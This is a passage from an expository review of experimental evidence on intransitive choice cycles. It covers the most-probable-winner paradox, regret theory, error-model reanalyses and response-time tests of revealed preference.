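| B | 1, 6, 8 | 6 meets C's 3 or 5, or 8 meets any of C's prizes |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 3 meets A's 2, or 5 or 7 meets A's 2 or 4 |

If the lotteries are independent, each comparison has nine equally likely outcomes. A pays more than B in five of them, B pays more than C in five, and C pays more than A in five. A person who always chooses the lottery more likely to pay the larger prize therefore makes cyclic choices, although all three have an average prize of 5.

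This rule treats every advantage in payoff equally, however large, which makes it an extreme case of Tversky's additive difference model. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, argue that following the rule can be sensible. If a manager rewards only the broker whose portfolio earns the most, a broker who wants the reward should care about the chance of winning, not the margin.

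### Butler and Pogrebna's cycles

Butler and Pogrebna used the paradox to help design 11 sets of three gambles for ordinary choices, with no bonus for beating the alternative. In Triple 4, X pays £15 with a two-thirds chance and otherwise £3, Y pays £10 for certain, and Z pays £27 with a one-third chance and otherwise £5. One hundred students at the University of Warwick chose between every pair in every triple. They then ranked the three gambles in each triple, did an unrelated task, and repeated the choices and rankings. At the end, each student played out one of their choices for money.

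Outside the control triple, 26.5% of answer patterns were cycles. This is close to the 25% expected from coin flips, so the average alone is weak evidence of intransitive preferences. But in Triple 4, 59% of patterns were cycles, compared with 6% in the control triple. A modest change to Triple 4, mainly swapping the lowest prizes of X and Z, reduced the number of cycles from 119 out of 200 to 42.

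Butler and Pogrebna give two reasons to think error does not explain the cycles. The 51 students who changed the fewest answers averaged 6.2 cycles out of a possible 20, compared with 4.6 for the others. Across the ten main triples, students gave the same three answers both times in 366 of 1,000 cases, and 117 of those 366 were cycles.

The second figure is much higher than error would usually produce. Students changed 32% of their answers, which implies an average error rate of .20. If everyone had a ranking and made errors at this rate on every pair, the expected number of repeated cycles would be about 17 in 1,000 occasions. Even if everyone answered at random, it would be only 31. Errors concentrated on one pair in each triple could produce more, so a proper test must estimate a separate error rate for each pair.

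The students' rankings are also hard to reconcile with a fixed mixture of rankings. If people choose by a ranking, even one that changes, Y cannot come first among all three gambles more often than it beats Z alone. In Triple 4, students put Y first 48.5% of the time but chose it over Z only 35.5% of the time. This suggests that adding X to the choice changed how some students compared Y and Z, but it does not show that anyone has cyclic preferences.

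Most of the cycles ran in the opposite direction to the one the paradox predicts. In Triple 4, students typically chose the certain £10 over X, Z over the certain £10, and X over Z. A person who chooses whichever option is more likely to win would make the opposite choice in all three pairs.

### Birnbaum's reanalysis

In 2020, Birnbaum fitted the true-and-error model to these data. The clearest evidence of true cycles came from three triples, and the cycles in all three ran in this unexpected direction.

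| Triple | Students who gave the cycle twice, out of 100 | Estimated share with the true cycle | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26 | 51% | 40–62% |
| 7 | 12 | 34% | 19–52% |
| 10 | 17 | 38% | 24–59% |

Many people whose true preferences are cyclic will make at least one error in six answers, so the estimated shares are higher than the numbers who repeated the cycle. The estimate for this direction averages 18% over all 11 triples. Cycles in the direction of the most probable winner were less common, and the evidence for them was convincing only in Triple 3, where seven students repeated the cycle. A model without cycles fit significantly worse in 8 of the 11 triples. According to Birnbaum, Butler agreed in a reply that the gambles had produced systematic violations of transitivity.

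The 51% estimate for Triple 4 is not reliable, because the model fits that triple badly. On the first pass, 59 students gave the common cycle. On the second pass, 33 of them switched to another pattern, while only 13 other students switched to the cycle. The model requires these two numbers to be about equal. The fitted model also assigned 37% of students to the opposite cycle, which no student gave on both passes.

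Birnbaum suggests that ranking the gambles between the two passes may have changed some students' preferences. If so, the model counts some real changes of preference as errors. But the 26 repeated cycles in Triple 4 are still far too many for error to explain. Birnbaum's table shows that students changed 37% to 42% of their answers on the three pairs in this triple, which implies error rates of .24 to .30. At those rates, at most about three in 100 students with a fixed ranking would give the same cycle twice.

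### Thirty sessions per person

An experiment with two passes cannot show whether a few people always have a cycle or many people have one occasionally. Birnbaum therefore asked 24 students about the four triples with the most evidence of cycles, using prizes in dollars. Each student completed 30 short sessions online within two hours and answered each question twice per session, for 60 answers per pair. Birnbaum dropped two students who had apparently answered at random.

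Both gambles in a pair now paid according to the colour of the same marble, so students could work out which was more likely to win by counting the colours on which each paid more. For 20 of the 22 students, the most common true pattern was a ranking. By the model's estimate, 14% of all true patterns were cycles, and seven students had cycles significantly more often than error could explain.

| Participant | Estimated share of true patterns that are cycles | Main direction |
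|---|---|---|
| S12 | 95% | Most probable winner |
| S17 | 52% | Most probable winner |
| S20 | 45% | Most probable winner |
| S23 | 33% | Reverse |
| S15 | 22% | Reverse |
| S13 | 19% | Reverse |
| S18 | 8% | Reverse |

S12 is the clearest case of a stable cycle, and the only person whose answers fit the most-probable-winner rule in all four triples. S17 gave the same cycle 110 times out of 120 in two of the triples, but gave a ranking 113 times out of 120 in the other two. This student's preferences were therefore very stable, but cyclic only for some gambles.

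Choice proportions calculated over a whole experiment can fail to reveal a cycle that someone follows for only part of it, as happened with student S20. For 21 sessions, S20 gave mostly rankings in two of the triples and a changing mix of patterns in the others. In the last nine sessions, 71 of S20's 72 patterns were the most-probable-winner cycle. Over the whole experiment, in the first triple, S20 chose X over Y 45% of the time, Y over Z every time, and Z over X 33% of the time. These proportions satisfy both WST and TI, so neither test would have detected the cycle.

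Consistent answers may not reflect preferences, however. Birnbaum included questions in which one gamble was plainly better, and five students chose the worse gamble more than half the time. Two of them did so every time, although their answers to the main questions were 99% consistent. They seem to have followed a rule of always choosing the gamble with the narrower range of prizes. The seven students whose choices were cyclic chose the better gamble at least 88% of the time, so they were paying attention, but they too may have adopted a simple rule to get through hundreds of similar questions. Birnbaum accepts that the design may have led some students to construct the cyclic preferences they showed.

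### Do preferences hold still within a session?

The true-and-error model can distinguish changing rankings from cycles only if the rankings usually last for a whole session. Suppose Jim's adviser switched among her three rankings at random before every question. She would change 44% of her answers when asked again, which implies an error rate of one third. The model would fit her answers perfectly as one fixed cycle with errors, even though she always has a ranking.

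Part of Birnbaum's evidence that repeated answers are not independent comes from Regenwetter and colleagues' own experiment, which included filler choices that were meant to make them independent. Birnbaum compared every pair of the 20 passes through the questions and found that, for 15 of the 18 participants, answers agreed less when the passes were further apart in time. If time made no difference, the probability of a result this lopsided would be .004.

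According to Birnbaum, Regenwetter and colleagues replied in 2013 that later tests of this kind had an unknown false-alarm rate, and that the tests' results did not replicate on other choices by the same participants. Birnbaum answered that the false-alarm rate for a test at the 5% level was 4.7% in the critics' own simulations, and that the other choices also showed dependence.

The 30-session experiment supports Birnbaum on this point. Students changed 13.5% of their answers within a session but 18.1% between sessions, and for most of them, answers differed more between sessions that were further apart. If they had drawn a new ranking for every question, the two rates would have been equal. But the gap is modest, and some preferences probably changed within a session. Birnbaum cites his simulations with Quan, in which the test of transitivity still gave the right answer when preferences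 changed during sessions.

Dependence between answers is a bigger problem for the significance tests based on TI than for TI itself. If a person's mixture of rankings drifts during an experiment, their average choice probabilities still satisfy TI, as long as the experimenter spreads the questions evenly over time. But 20 related answers do not provide the same information as 20 independent ones, so the p-values for Tversky's students and for later participants are less exact than they appear.

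The strongest cases hold whoever is right about independence. Butler and Pogrebna calculate that a person who draws a new ranking for every question and makes no errors would give any particular cycle at most 30% of the time, and would give the same cycle twice at most 9% of the time. In Triple 4, 26% of students gave the same cycle twice. S12's estimated choice probabilities add up to about 2.8 around the cycle and fail both WST and TI, so changing rankings and errors that are equally likely in both directions cannot explain them.

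## Cycles predicted by regret theory

In the most common cycle in Butler and Pogrebna's Triple 4, students chose a certain £10 over a good chance of £15, the good chance of £15 over a small chance of £27, and the small chance of £27 over the certain £10. Economists had been looking for cycles of this form since the 1980s, because regret theory predicts them.

David Bell published a version of regret theory in 1982, as did Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden. They assumed that people choosing between two gambles think about how they will feel if the one they reject pays more. The appeal of a gamble then depends partly on the alternative, which makes cycles possible.

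### How regret can produce a cycle

Regret theory describes a gamble, or "act", by what it pays in each state of the world, such as each possible draw from an urn. A person chooses x over y when

p₁Q[u(x₁) − u(y₁)] + … + pₙQ[u(xₙ) − u(yₙ)] > 0.

Here p₁ is the probability of the first state, x₁ and y₁ are what the two acts pay in that state, and u measures how much the person values money. The function Q converts the gap between the payoffs into anticipated regret or relief. Q increases with the gap, and equal gaps in opposite directions cancel out. For a regret-averse person, Q grows faster than proportionally, so one large gap counts for more than two smaller gaps with the same total.

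If Q is a straight line, the formula reduces to expected utility, which is transitive. Otherwise it is a case of Tversky's additive difference model, with states in place of attributes. His theorem then implies that preferences among some acts are cyclic when there are three or more states.

Take three acts and three equally likely states:

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 2 | 3 |
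| G | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| H | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Let u(x) = x and Q(d) = d³. F pays 1 less than G in the first two states and 2 more in the third, so the sum before weighting by probability is −1 − 1 + 8 = 6, and the person chooses F over G. The payoff differences are −1, +2 and −1 for G minus H, and +2, −1 and −1 for H minus F. These sums are also 6, so the person chooses G over H and H over F.

All three acts are the same lottery, with a one-third chance each of 1, 2 and 3, so someone who evaluates each act separately would be indifferent among them. In regret theory, choices also depend on which payoffs fall in the same state. This is also true if people choose whichever act is more likely to pay more, but that rule produces the opposite cycle. People following it choose G over F, H over G, and F over H, because the chosen act pays more in two of the three states.

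### From preference reversals to cycles

Loomes and Sugden thought regret might explain preference reversals, which psychologists first reported in 1971. In the classic experiment, people consider two bets, one with a good chance of a modest prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. Many choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one.

These answers could come from a cycle. Suppose someone prefers the long shot to £4 for certain, £4 to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the long shot. They will price the long shot above £4 and the safer bet below it, but choose the safer bet when offered the two.

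Another explanation is that people may think differently when they price a gamble than when they choose between gambles. The usual pricing method could also distort their answers. Experimenters ask for a minimum selling price, draw a random offer, and buy the gamble if the offer is at least that price. Several economists showed in the late 1980s that people with transitive preferences may gain by stating a price other than their true minimum if they violate other assumptions of expected utility.

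In *Preference Reversal* (1989), Loomes, Starmer and Sugden therefore left out pricing and reproduced the pattern using only choices. In *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods* (1991), they then tested 200 people, who each answered 20 questions. Fifteen of these questions covered every pair in five sets of three acts, and the experiment used ten such sets in all.

Each participant drew a sealed envelope containing a ticket numbered from 1 to 100, and each act paid an amount that depended on the ticket. At the end, the participant rolled a die to select one question and received what their chosen act paid for their ticket. To reduce mistakes, the experimenters put the three questions from most triples on the same page. They also let participants read all the questions first and change their answers, which made it easy for them to treat the 20 questions as one decision.

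The following triple produced the most cycles.

| Act | 40% of tickets | 30% of tickets | 30% of tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | £10 | £3 | £3 |
| Safer bet | £7.50 | £7.50 | £1 |
| Sure thing | £5 | £5 | £5 |

With the cubic Q from the earlier example, the probability-weighted sum favours the safer bet over the long shot by 18.7, the sure thing over the safer bet by 8.3, and the long shot over the sure thing by 45.2. The last figure is so high because the long shot pays £5 more on 40% of tickets, and cubing gives this gap far more weight than the £2 gaps on the rest. Of the 100 people who faced this triple, 28 made choices that formed the predicted cycle and one made choices that formed its reverse.

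Over all ten triples, 169 of the 1,000 sets of answers were predicted cycles (17%) and 35 were reverse cycles (3.5%). Ninety-eight people gave only predicted cycles, 19 only reverse cycles, 11 both kinds and 72 none. The evidence for regret theory is the imbalance between the two directions. The total number of cycles is unremarkable, since coin flips would produce 125 of each kind on average.

Loomes and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that participants treated the whole experiment as a single large lottery over 20 questions and chose the best combination of answers. The two opposite cycles both involve choosing each act in the triple exactly once, so they contribute the same chances to the large lottery. Someone thinking this way would have no reason to prefer one cycle to the other.

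### Could errors explain the imbalance?

Loomes and colleagues assumed that random errors would make the two cycles equally common. Under the true-and-error model, this assumption is wrong when some rankings are more common than others or when people make more errors on some pairs.

Sopher and Gigliotti (1993), in *Intransitive cycles*, ran two new experiments and estimated how many people had each ranking of the options and how often those people erred on each pair. A model that also allowed some people to have cyclic preferences fit no better than one with only rankings and errors. Sopher and Gigliotti concluded that the cycles came from random error.

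In *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty*, Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008) show why the original data cannot settle the question. They use three gambles from the 1991 experiment: a 30% chance of £15, a 55% chance of £7 and a 70% chance of £6. Of the 100 people who faced these choices, 23 gave the predicted cycle and none gave the reverse. One explanation is that 23% truly have cyclic preferences and nobody makes errors.

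But the data also fit a model in which everyone has a ranking and sometimes chooses against it by mistake. In this model, about 79% of people rank the £6 gamble above the £7 gamble and the £7 gamble above the £15 gamble. They err 1% of the time between the £7 and £15 gambles, 9% between £6 and £7, and 31% between £6 and £15. Someone with this ranking makes the predicted cycle of choices .99 × .91 × .31 = 28% of the time, which accounts for about 22 of the 23 cycles.

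These error rates are odd, because people usually err least when choosing between the two options they rank furthest apart, which here are the £6 and £15 gambles. But those two gambles are also the least alike, which may make them harder to compare. The experimenters asked each question only once, so their data do not show how often people erred.

### One payoff listed twice

The layout of the questions could also have caused cycles. In the triple with 28 cycles, the choice between the long shot and the safer bet had three columns, and £7.50 appeared in two of them. In the choice between the safer bet and the sure thing, the experimenters merged these two columns into one, because neither option's payoff differed between them. The probability of winning £7.50 was 70% both times, but people tend to give a payoff more weight when it is listed under two states than under one, which is known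 as the event-splitting effect.

A person influenced by event-splitting would find the safer bet more attractive against the long shot than against the sure thing. Birnbaum and Schmidt calculate how large this effect could be, using the same amounts in dollars and a model that values each gamble separately but gives each listed payoff its own weight.

| Choice | Payoffs as listed | Value in the model |
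|---|---|---|
| Long shot or safer bet | $10, $3, $3 or $7.50, $7.50, $1 | 4.33 or 5.33 |
| Safer bet or sure thing | $7.50, $1 or $5, $5 | 3.79 or 5.00 |
| Sure thing or long shot | $5, $5 or $10, $3 | 5.00 or 5.01 |

This person chooses the safer bet, then the sure thing, then the long shot, which is the cycle regret theory predicts. The model shows that this cycle can appear even when someone never compares one gamble's payoffs with the other's. It does not show that event-splitting would reliably produce the cycle, because the last choice is almost a tie.

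The same problem affects tests of salience theory, which Bordalo and colleagues proposed in 2012. In that theory, people pay most attention to the states where the payoffs contrast most sharply. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that regret theory and salience theory both fit a general framework in which the strength of a preference depends on the two options jointly. In both, changing which payoffs occur together can change a choice, even if each gamble's own probabilities stay the same.

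An experimenter can test this by keeping the two lotteries fixed and varying how their payoffs line up, but this often changes how many times each payoff is listed. Suppose two gambles each pay a prize half the time. If one coin decides both, there are two states and each prize is listed once, whereas separate coins create four states and each prize is listed twice. People might then choose differently because of the extra listings rather than the new alignment of payoffs.

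Starmer and Sugden tested the two effects separately in *Testing for Juxtaposition and Event-Splitting Effects* (1993). They concluded that event-splitting largely caused the effects that earlier experimenters had attributed to the way payoffs line up. This is a serious problem for regret theory, because the effect of lining up payoffs is more basic to the theory than cycles are.

The evidence for the cycles held up better. In *Testing Alternative Explanations of Cyclical Choices*, Starmer and Sugden (1998) replicated the imbalance between predicted and reverse cycles and found that event-splitting did not cause it. One triple consisted of a 30% chance of £18, a 60% chance of £8 and a certain £4. In the original display, 12% of people gave the predicted cycle and 2% the reverse. When the experimenters listed each payoff the same number of times in every question, the figures were 11% and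 3%.

Cycles were more common, and more often in the predicted direction, when a table showed the acts' payoffs state by state than when the experimenters described the acts separately. For triples in which the lowest payoff was above zero, the rate of the predicted cycle fell from about 19.5% with the table to about 9% with separate descriptions. Regret theory can explain this if tables make it easier to compare what the two acts pay in the same state.

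Humphrey (1998), in *Non-transitive Choice*, doubted that Starmer and Sugden had ruled out event-splitting, because a different group had answered each version. In the triple with the £18 prize, the first question was identical in two versions, yet the two groups answered it significantly differently. Humphrey therefore had the same 80 people answer every version of three triples. The table gives the share who showed the predicted cycle.

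| Prizes | £8, £14 or £15 prize listed unevenly | Listed evenly, more columns | Listed evenly, fewer columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| £18, £8, £4 | 13.8% | 16.3% | 8.8% |
| £31.50, £14, £7 | 17.5% | 10.0% | 11.3% |
| £32, £15, £12.50 | 17.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% |

The reverse cycle never exceeded 2.5%. In the pooled counts, the predicted cycle made up 16% of answers with uneven listing and 11% with even listing. Event-splitting may therefore account for about a third of these cycles, though Humphrey's direct tests found significant event-splitting effects in only 2 of 21 comparisons. Event-splitting cannot explain why even listing still produced 51 predicted cycles and only 3 reverse ones.

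The cycles did not depend on certainty either, since they also appeared in the third triple, which contained no sure thing. They also persisted with larger prizes. The second triple's prizes were 75% higher than the first's, but the total share of cycles fell only from 13.8% to 11.9%.

Humphrey also asked some questions twice. In the triple with the £18 prize, 11 of the 80 people gave the predicted cycle the first time, and 11 did the second time. He doesn't report how many people gave it both times, so the result could come from 11 people with stable cycles or from a different 11 making errors each time.

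### Asking each question twice

Birnbaum and Schmidt dealt with both problems in one design. They used the triple that had produced the most cycles in 1991, with dollar prizes, and always showed all three columns. Each of 314 students in California answered every question twice, with other questions in between.

The students gave 47 predicted cycles and 47 reverse cycles over the two rounds. Only two people gave the predicted cycle both times, and four gave the reverse both times. A model in which each person ranks the options and sometimes makes errors fit the data acceptably. Allowing some people to have truly cyclic preferences did not significantly improve the fit, and the estimated share of such people was about 3%.

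A second study, of 103 students in Germany, produced small but statistically significant estimates of true cycles. About 7% of the students had a true cycle in the same triple, 5% in the predicted direction and 2% in the reverse. In the triple with prizes of 18, 8 and 4, about 2% had the predicted cycle and almost nobody had the reverse.

The estimated error rates also help interpret the older data. The Californian students erred on 13% to 16% of answers. At those rates, someone with a fixed ranking would give the predicted cycle at most 12% of the time, compared with the 28% observed in 1991. In the German study, error rates for the second triple were 2% to 5%, which would produce the predicted cycle at most 5% of the time. In Britain, 16% of people gave that cycle in 1991, and 11% did in 1998 with even listing. Errors alone would therefore explain the British results only if people in Britain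 erred much more often than those in the German study.

More puzzlingly, the Californian answers showed no imbalance even before any correction for error, so the results differ between experiments as well as between methods of analysis. Incentives are one possible reason. Loomes and colleagues and Humphrey played out a choice for every participant, whereas Birnbaum and Schmidt did so for only ten of the Californian students and paid the German students a flat €5. People with little at stake have less to regret. However, the samples also differed in other ways.

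How experimenters describe the gambles also matters. In *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, Birnbaum and Schmidt (2009) offered a 50% chance of $100, a 90% chance of about $50 and a sure payment of $30 to $37. They gave the probability of each payoff but did not say which payoffs would occur together. Among 127 students and 162 people recruited online, almost nobody gave the same cycle twice, and the average error rate was about 7%. This suggests that the regret cycle is rare when gambles are described in this ordinary way, but it does not contradict regret theory, which requires states in which to compare payoffs.

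That experiment tested two other theories that predict the opposite cycle. In one, the possible payoffs in both gambles help determine what a person counts as a gain or a loss. Neither theory's predicted cycle appeared often enough to reject a model in which everyone had a ranking. By contrast, Birnbaum and Schmidt note that in 2003 Blavatskyy found cycles in that opposite direction among about 55% of participants. He showed participants nine past results from each gamble instead of stating probabilities, so they may have had to judge the gambles quite differently.

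### A test built around each person

Even a regret-averse person may show no cycle in a given triple of gambles, because one may be clearly better for them than another. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2014), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, therefore measured each participant's regret function and designed gambles to fit it. They tested 54 students in Rotterdam and excluded four whose answers to repeated questions differed greatly.

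They first constructed a scale of utility. Each student's choices revealed the amount x₁ for which a one-third chance of x₁, and otherwise €11, was as good as a one-third chance of €20, and otherwise €16. The rise from €20 to x₁ just makes up for the drop from €16 to €11. They then replaced €20 with x₁ to find x₂ in the same way, and continued up to x₅. Every step makes up for the same drop, so the steps are equal in utility whatever the shape of Q. The average scale was €20, €33, €46, €61, €76 and €90.

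They then measured Q. In one task they found the amount z that made two gambles equally good to a student. One gamble paid x₄ with a 75% chance and €20 otherwise, and the other paid x₃ with a 75% chance and z otherwise. The first gamble is better by one step 75% of the time, and the second is better by the gap between €20 and z the other 25%. For the gambles to be equally good, that gap must count three times as much as one step. If Q were a straight line, z would be three steps above €20, at about €61. The average z was about €43, less than two steps above €20. By this and similar measurements, 35 of the 50 students had a regret-averse Q.

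The researchers built 14 triples for each student out of the amounts on that student's own scale. In one of them, the acts paid these numbers of steps above €20, in three equally likely states:

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 |

A is two steps better than B in one state and one step worse in the other two. The same is true of B against C and of C against A, so the gaps are the same as those of F, G and H. Regret theory predicts that anyone whose Q gives a two-step gap more than twice the weight of a one-step gap will choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

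Averaged over the 14 triples, only 4% of answers were cycles in the direction regret theory predicts, and 6% were cycles in the reverse direction. Errors in measuring the scale or in the final choices do not seem to explain why there were so few. Using 24 different sets of assumptions, Baillon and colleagues simulated 2,400 versions of the experiment with participants who followed regret theory but made errors. Between about 25% and 79% of the simulated answers were cycles, usually in the predicted direction.

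There was slight evidence of regret among the students whose Q clearly differed from a straight line. Those with a more regret-averse Q gave more predicted cycles, but none of these students gave more than three in 14 triples. Across the whole group, students with a more regret-averse Q tended to give fewer predicted cycles, contrary to regret theory.

A better explanation may be that the researchers had measured how the students weighted probabilities, not how they felt regret. In prospect theory, people evaluate each gamble separately, and they usually give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Most of the students' answers fit this pattern. The average z of €43, for example, is about 1.8 steps above €20, which is what someone would give if they treated a 75% chance as a 64% chance, since 1.8 ÷ (1 + 1.8) = .64. Prospect theory also predicted the students'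 choices in the 14 triples better than regret theory did, though not perfectly.

### What is left of the regret cycle

When experimenters listed payoffs evenly, the predicted cycle made up about 11% of the answers in Humphrey's experiment, 3% to 8% in Birnbaum and Schmidt's first paper and 4% in Baillon and colleagues' paper. Estimates that separate error from true preference put the share of people with this cycle at 2% to 5%. That is well below the 17% of answers in the 1991 experiment. Nobody has shown that the remaining British cycles would persist if the same people answered again.

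Butler and Pogrebna's Triple 4 is the main exception, because 26 of 100 students gave a cycle of this form twice. This is good evidence of a cycle, but not that regret caused it. Regret theory makes a definite prediction about a long shot, a safer bet and a sure thing only if the safer bet wins in every state where the long shot does. If the gambles are independent, the theory allows cycles in either direction.

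Regret could still affect choices without often producing cycles. Suppose we add a small bonus to what F pays in every state. A person with the cubic Q stops choosing H over F, and so no longer has a cycle, once the bonus exceeds 0.33. If the power is 1.37, the average that Baillon and colleagues estimated, rather than 3, a bonus of 0.13 is enough. Since the acts pay 2 on average, someone with this Q would have cycles only among gambles that are nearly equal in value, even if regret influenced every choice they made.

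This argument does not defend the theory against the Rotterdam experiment, where the researchers had made the gambles equal in this way. It also makes Starmer and Sugden's 1993 result more important. If regret matters, the way payoffs line up should affect choices even when there is no cycle, but they found that most of the apparent effect came from event-splitting.

Regret might also work in ways the formula does not capture. Baillon and colleagues suggest that people may compare two gambles to decide what counts as a gain or a loss, and then evaluate each gamble much as prospect theory describes. Expected feedback may matter too. Humphrey cites evidence that people anticipate more regret when they expect to learn what the rejected gamble would have paid. He points out that his own participants would often never learn this, so they had little regret to anticipate. In the 1991 experiment,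 by contrast, anyone who opened their envelope could look up what both acts paid for their ticket.

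## Response times as evidence of real cycles

The analyses so far use what people chose but not how long they took. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues (2024) argue that response times can show whether a cycle comes from a person's preferences or from noise. They applied the idea to two existing experiments and concluded that it "provides conclusive evidence for the existence of nontransitive preferences".

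### Slow choices and close choices

The argument rests on two regularities that psychologists have observed for more than a century. When two options are further apart in value, people choose between them more consistently (the psychometric effect) and faster (the chronometric effect). Both effects appear in judgments with a right answer, such as which of two numbers is larger, and in matters of taste. In 1937, for example, Dashiell found them in people's choices between colours.

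The chronometric effect means that people spend the most time on the decisions that matter least to them, likely because it takes longer to discover that two options are nearly equal than to recognise a clear difference.

If most cycles came from noise, they should mainly include at least one choice between options the person finds nearly equal, and such choices tend to be slow. As a rough check, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues counted a choice as fast if the person's average time for that pair was below their median time for all choices. In the brain-scanner experiment by Kalenscher and colleagues, 90% of violations of weak stochastic transitivity (WST) involved only fast choices, compared with 54% in the 60-person experiment by Davis-Stober and colleagues.

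These figures are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how often chains of choices without a cycle are fast throughout. "Fast" is also relative to each person's own speed, so someone nearly indifferent between all the gambles would still make some fast choices.

### How response times can reveal a preference

The main analysis uses a more exact test. Let v(x,y) be the strength of a person's preference for x over y, which is positive if they prefer x and negative if they prefer y. With transitive preferences, v(x,y) can be the difference between two utilities, u(x) − u(y). The model doesn't require v to take this form, so it also covers regret theory and Tversky's additive difference model.

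The strength that the person feels varies from one occasion to the next:

felt strength = v(x,y) + noise.

The noise averages zero but can otherwise take almost any form, and it can differ between pairs. The person chooses x if the felt strength is positive and y if it is negative. The further the felt strength is from zero, the faster they choose.

In this model, a person can choose x more often than y and still prefer y. Suppose someone chooses x on 60% of occasions, each time with a felt strength of 1, and y on the other 40%, with a felt strength of 2. The average strength in favour of x is .6 × 1 − .4 × 2 = −.2, so by the model's definition this person prefers y. The preference would show in their response times, because they choose y faster than x.

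The test therefore asks which option the person has chosen more often by each possible deadline. It reveals a preference for x if, for every time t,

P(x chosen by time t) ≥ P(y chosen by time t),

and a strict preference if the inequality is also strict for some t. In the example, the person has chosen only y by the earliest deadlines, so the test doesn't reveal a preference for x.

The proof is short. Because stronger feelings produce faster choices, the choices made by a given deadline are exactly those with a felt strength above some level s. The condition therefore means that, for every s, strengths above s in favour of x are at least as common as strengths above s in favour of y. The average felt strength equals

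v(x,y) = ∫₀^∞ [P(strength for x > s) − P(strength for y > s)] ds.

If the term in brackets is never negative, the average can't be negative either. The researcher doesn't need to know the form of the noise or how quickly response time falls as strength rises.

*Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) proved this result for people with transitive preferences. The 2024 paper extends it by replacing the utility difference with v(x,y). If the test reveals that a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, these preferences form a revealed cycle, which the paper calls a revealed transitivity violation.

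### Why changing utilities cannot produce a revealed cycle

Someone who moves among several transitive rankings can violate WST, as Jim's adviser does. In this model, however, they can't produce a revealed cycle. Suppose the person has utility function u₁ on some occasions, u₂ on others, and so on, with probabilities w₁, w₂ and so on. Their average strength of preference for x over y is

w₁[u₁(x) − u₁(y)] + w₂[u₂(x) − u₂(y)] + … = U(x) − U(y),

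where U is the weighted average of the utility functions. An average of utility differences is itself a utility difference, so the average preferences are transitive. Adding errors doesn't change this, as long as they average zero on each pair.

Let the adviser's utility be 2 for the nearest place, 1 for the next and 0 for the furthest.

| Day | Ranking | A minus B | B minus C | C minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
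| Monday | A, B, C | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Wednesday | B, C, A | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Friday | C, A, B | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She chooses A over B on two days out of three, but her preference for B on Wednesdays is twice as strong, so she chooses B faster then. By the earliest deadlines she has chosen only B, so the test doesn't reveal a preference for A. The same happens with the other two pairs. The test can therefore distinguish her from a person with a real cycle, which choice proportions can't do.

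### Two participants

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues illustrate the test with two people from the brain-scanner experiment. The gambles again run from a, with the highest prize, to e, with the best chance of winning.

| Participant | Choice | Times out of 20 | Ahead at every deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | a over b | 11 | Yes |
| 26 | b over c | 16 | Yes |
| 26 | c over a | 12 | No |
| 27 | e over d | 13 | Yes |
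| 27 | d over c | 18 | Yes |
| 27 | c over e | 12 | Yes |

Both participants violate weak stochastic transitivity (WST). For participant 26, the test reveals preferences for a over b and b over c. This person chose c over a more often than not, but a was ahead at some deadlines, so the test is inconclusive for that pair and a transitive explanation remains possible. For participant 27, all three choices pass the test, so they form a revealed cycle.

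Participant 27's cycle runs in the opposite direction to the one Tversky predicted. This person chose based on the chance of winning when the gambles were one step apart, and based on the prize when they were two steps apart.

### How many cycles the test reveals

The test can assess a cycle only if it reveals a preference between the two gambles in every pair involved. The table gives the average results per participant, with triples and longer chains of gambles combined.

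| | Davis-Stober and colleagues | Kalenscher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 | 30 |
| Pairs with a revealed preference | 57% | 77% |
| Chains that the test can assess | 21% | 54% |
| Revealed cycles, as a share of those chains | 19.2% | 13.8% |
| Revealed cycles, as a share of WST violations | 19% | 40% |

Most WST violations therefore remain unexplained, since they could come from noise or from real cycles that the test failed to confirm. Of all chains, including those the test can't assess, revealed cycles make up only about 4% in the first experiment and 6% or 7% in the second.

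Revealed cycles make up about the same share of the chains the test can assess as WST violations do of all chains (19.2% against 20.8%, and 13.8% against 15.4%). Alós-Ferrer and colleagues take this as a sign that WST violations are not mainly noise, because otherwise removing the noisy choices should have made cycles much rarer. But the shares would also be similar if the test removed little noise.

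The study is still a working paper, according to EconPapers' *Details about Carlos Alós-Ferrer*, updated in January 2026. An undated CV by Garagnani lists a paper by the same three economists, "Transitivity Violations: Only Noise?", as rejected by *Econometrica* with an invitation to resubmit. In April 2026 Garagnani presented a version that covers more data. According to the seminar abstract, *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences and Behavioural Anomalies* (Alos-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2026) applies the method to "several different datasets" and again finds that a substantial share of violations reflects real preferences.

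### Twenty answers per pair

The theorem is about a person's true probabilities of choosing each option by each deadline, but one experiment recorded only 20 choices per pair, and the other only 12 per pair in each of four conditions. Participant 27 chose c over e 12 times out of 20, and a fair coin would land heads at least that often 25% of the time. If this person's true probability of choosing c over e were one half, their choices would satisfy WST.

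The choices are hard to reconcile with one fixed ranking, though. Someone who ranks e above d and d above c should find the choice between e and c the easiest of the three, but it was nearly even. A ranking that changes between trials is a better alternative explanation. The three proportions add up to 2.15, which exceeds the limit set by the triangle inequality by .15, but the standard error is about .17, so the excess could easily be chance. Response times would therefore have to rule out changing rankings, and there are only 20 of them for the choice between c and e, 12 for one answer and 8 for the other.

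According to the paper's appendix, the researchers applied the condition by estimating a smooth curve for the distribution of each answer's response times, weighting the curves by the choice proportions, subtracting one from the other, and checking whether the difference ever changed sign. They did not test whether the result could have arisen by chance. A preference counts as revealed even if the difference stays only just above zero.

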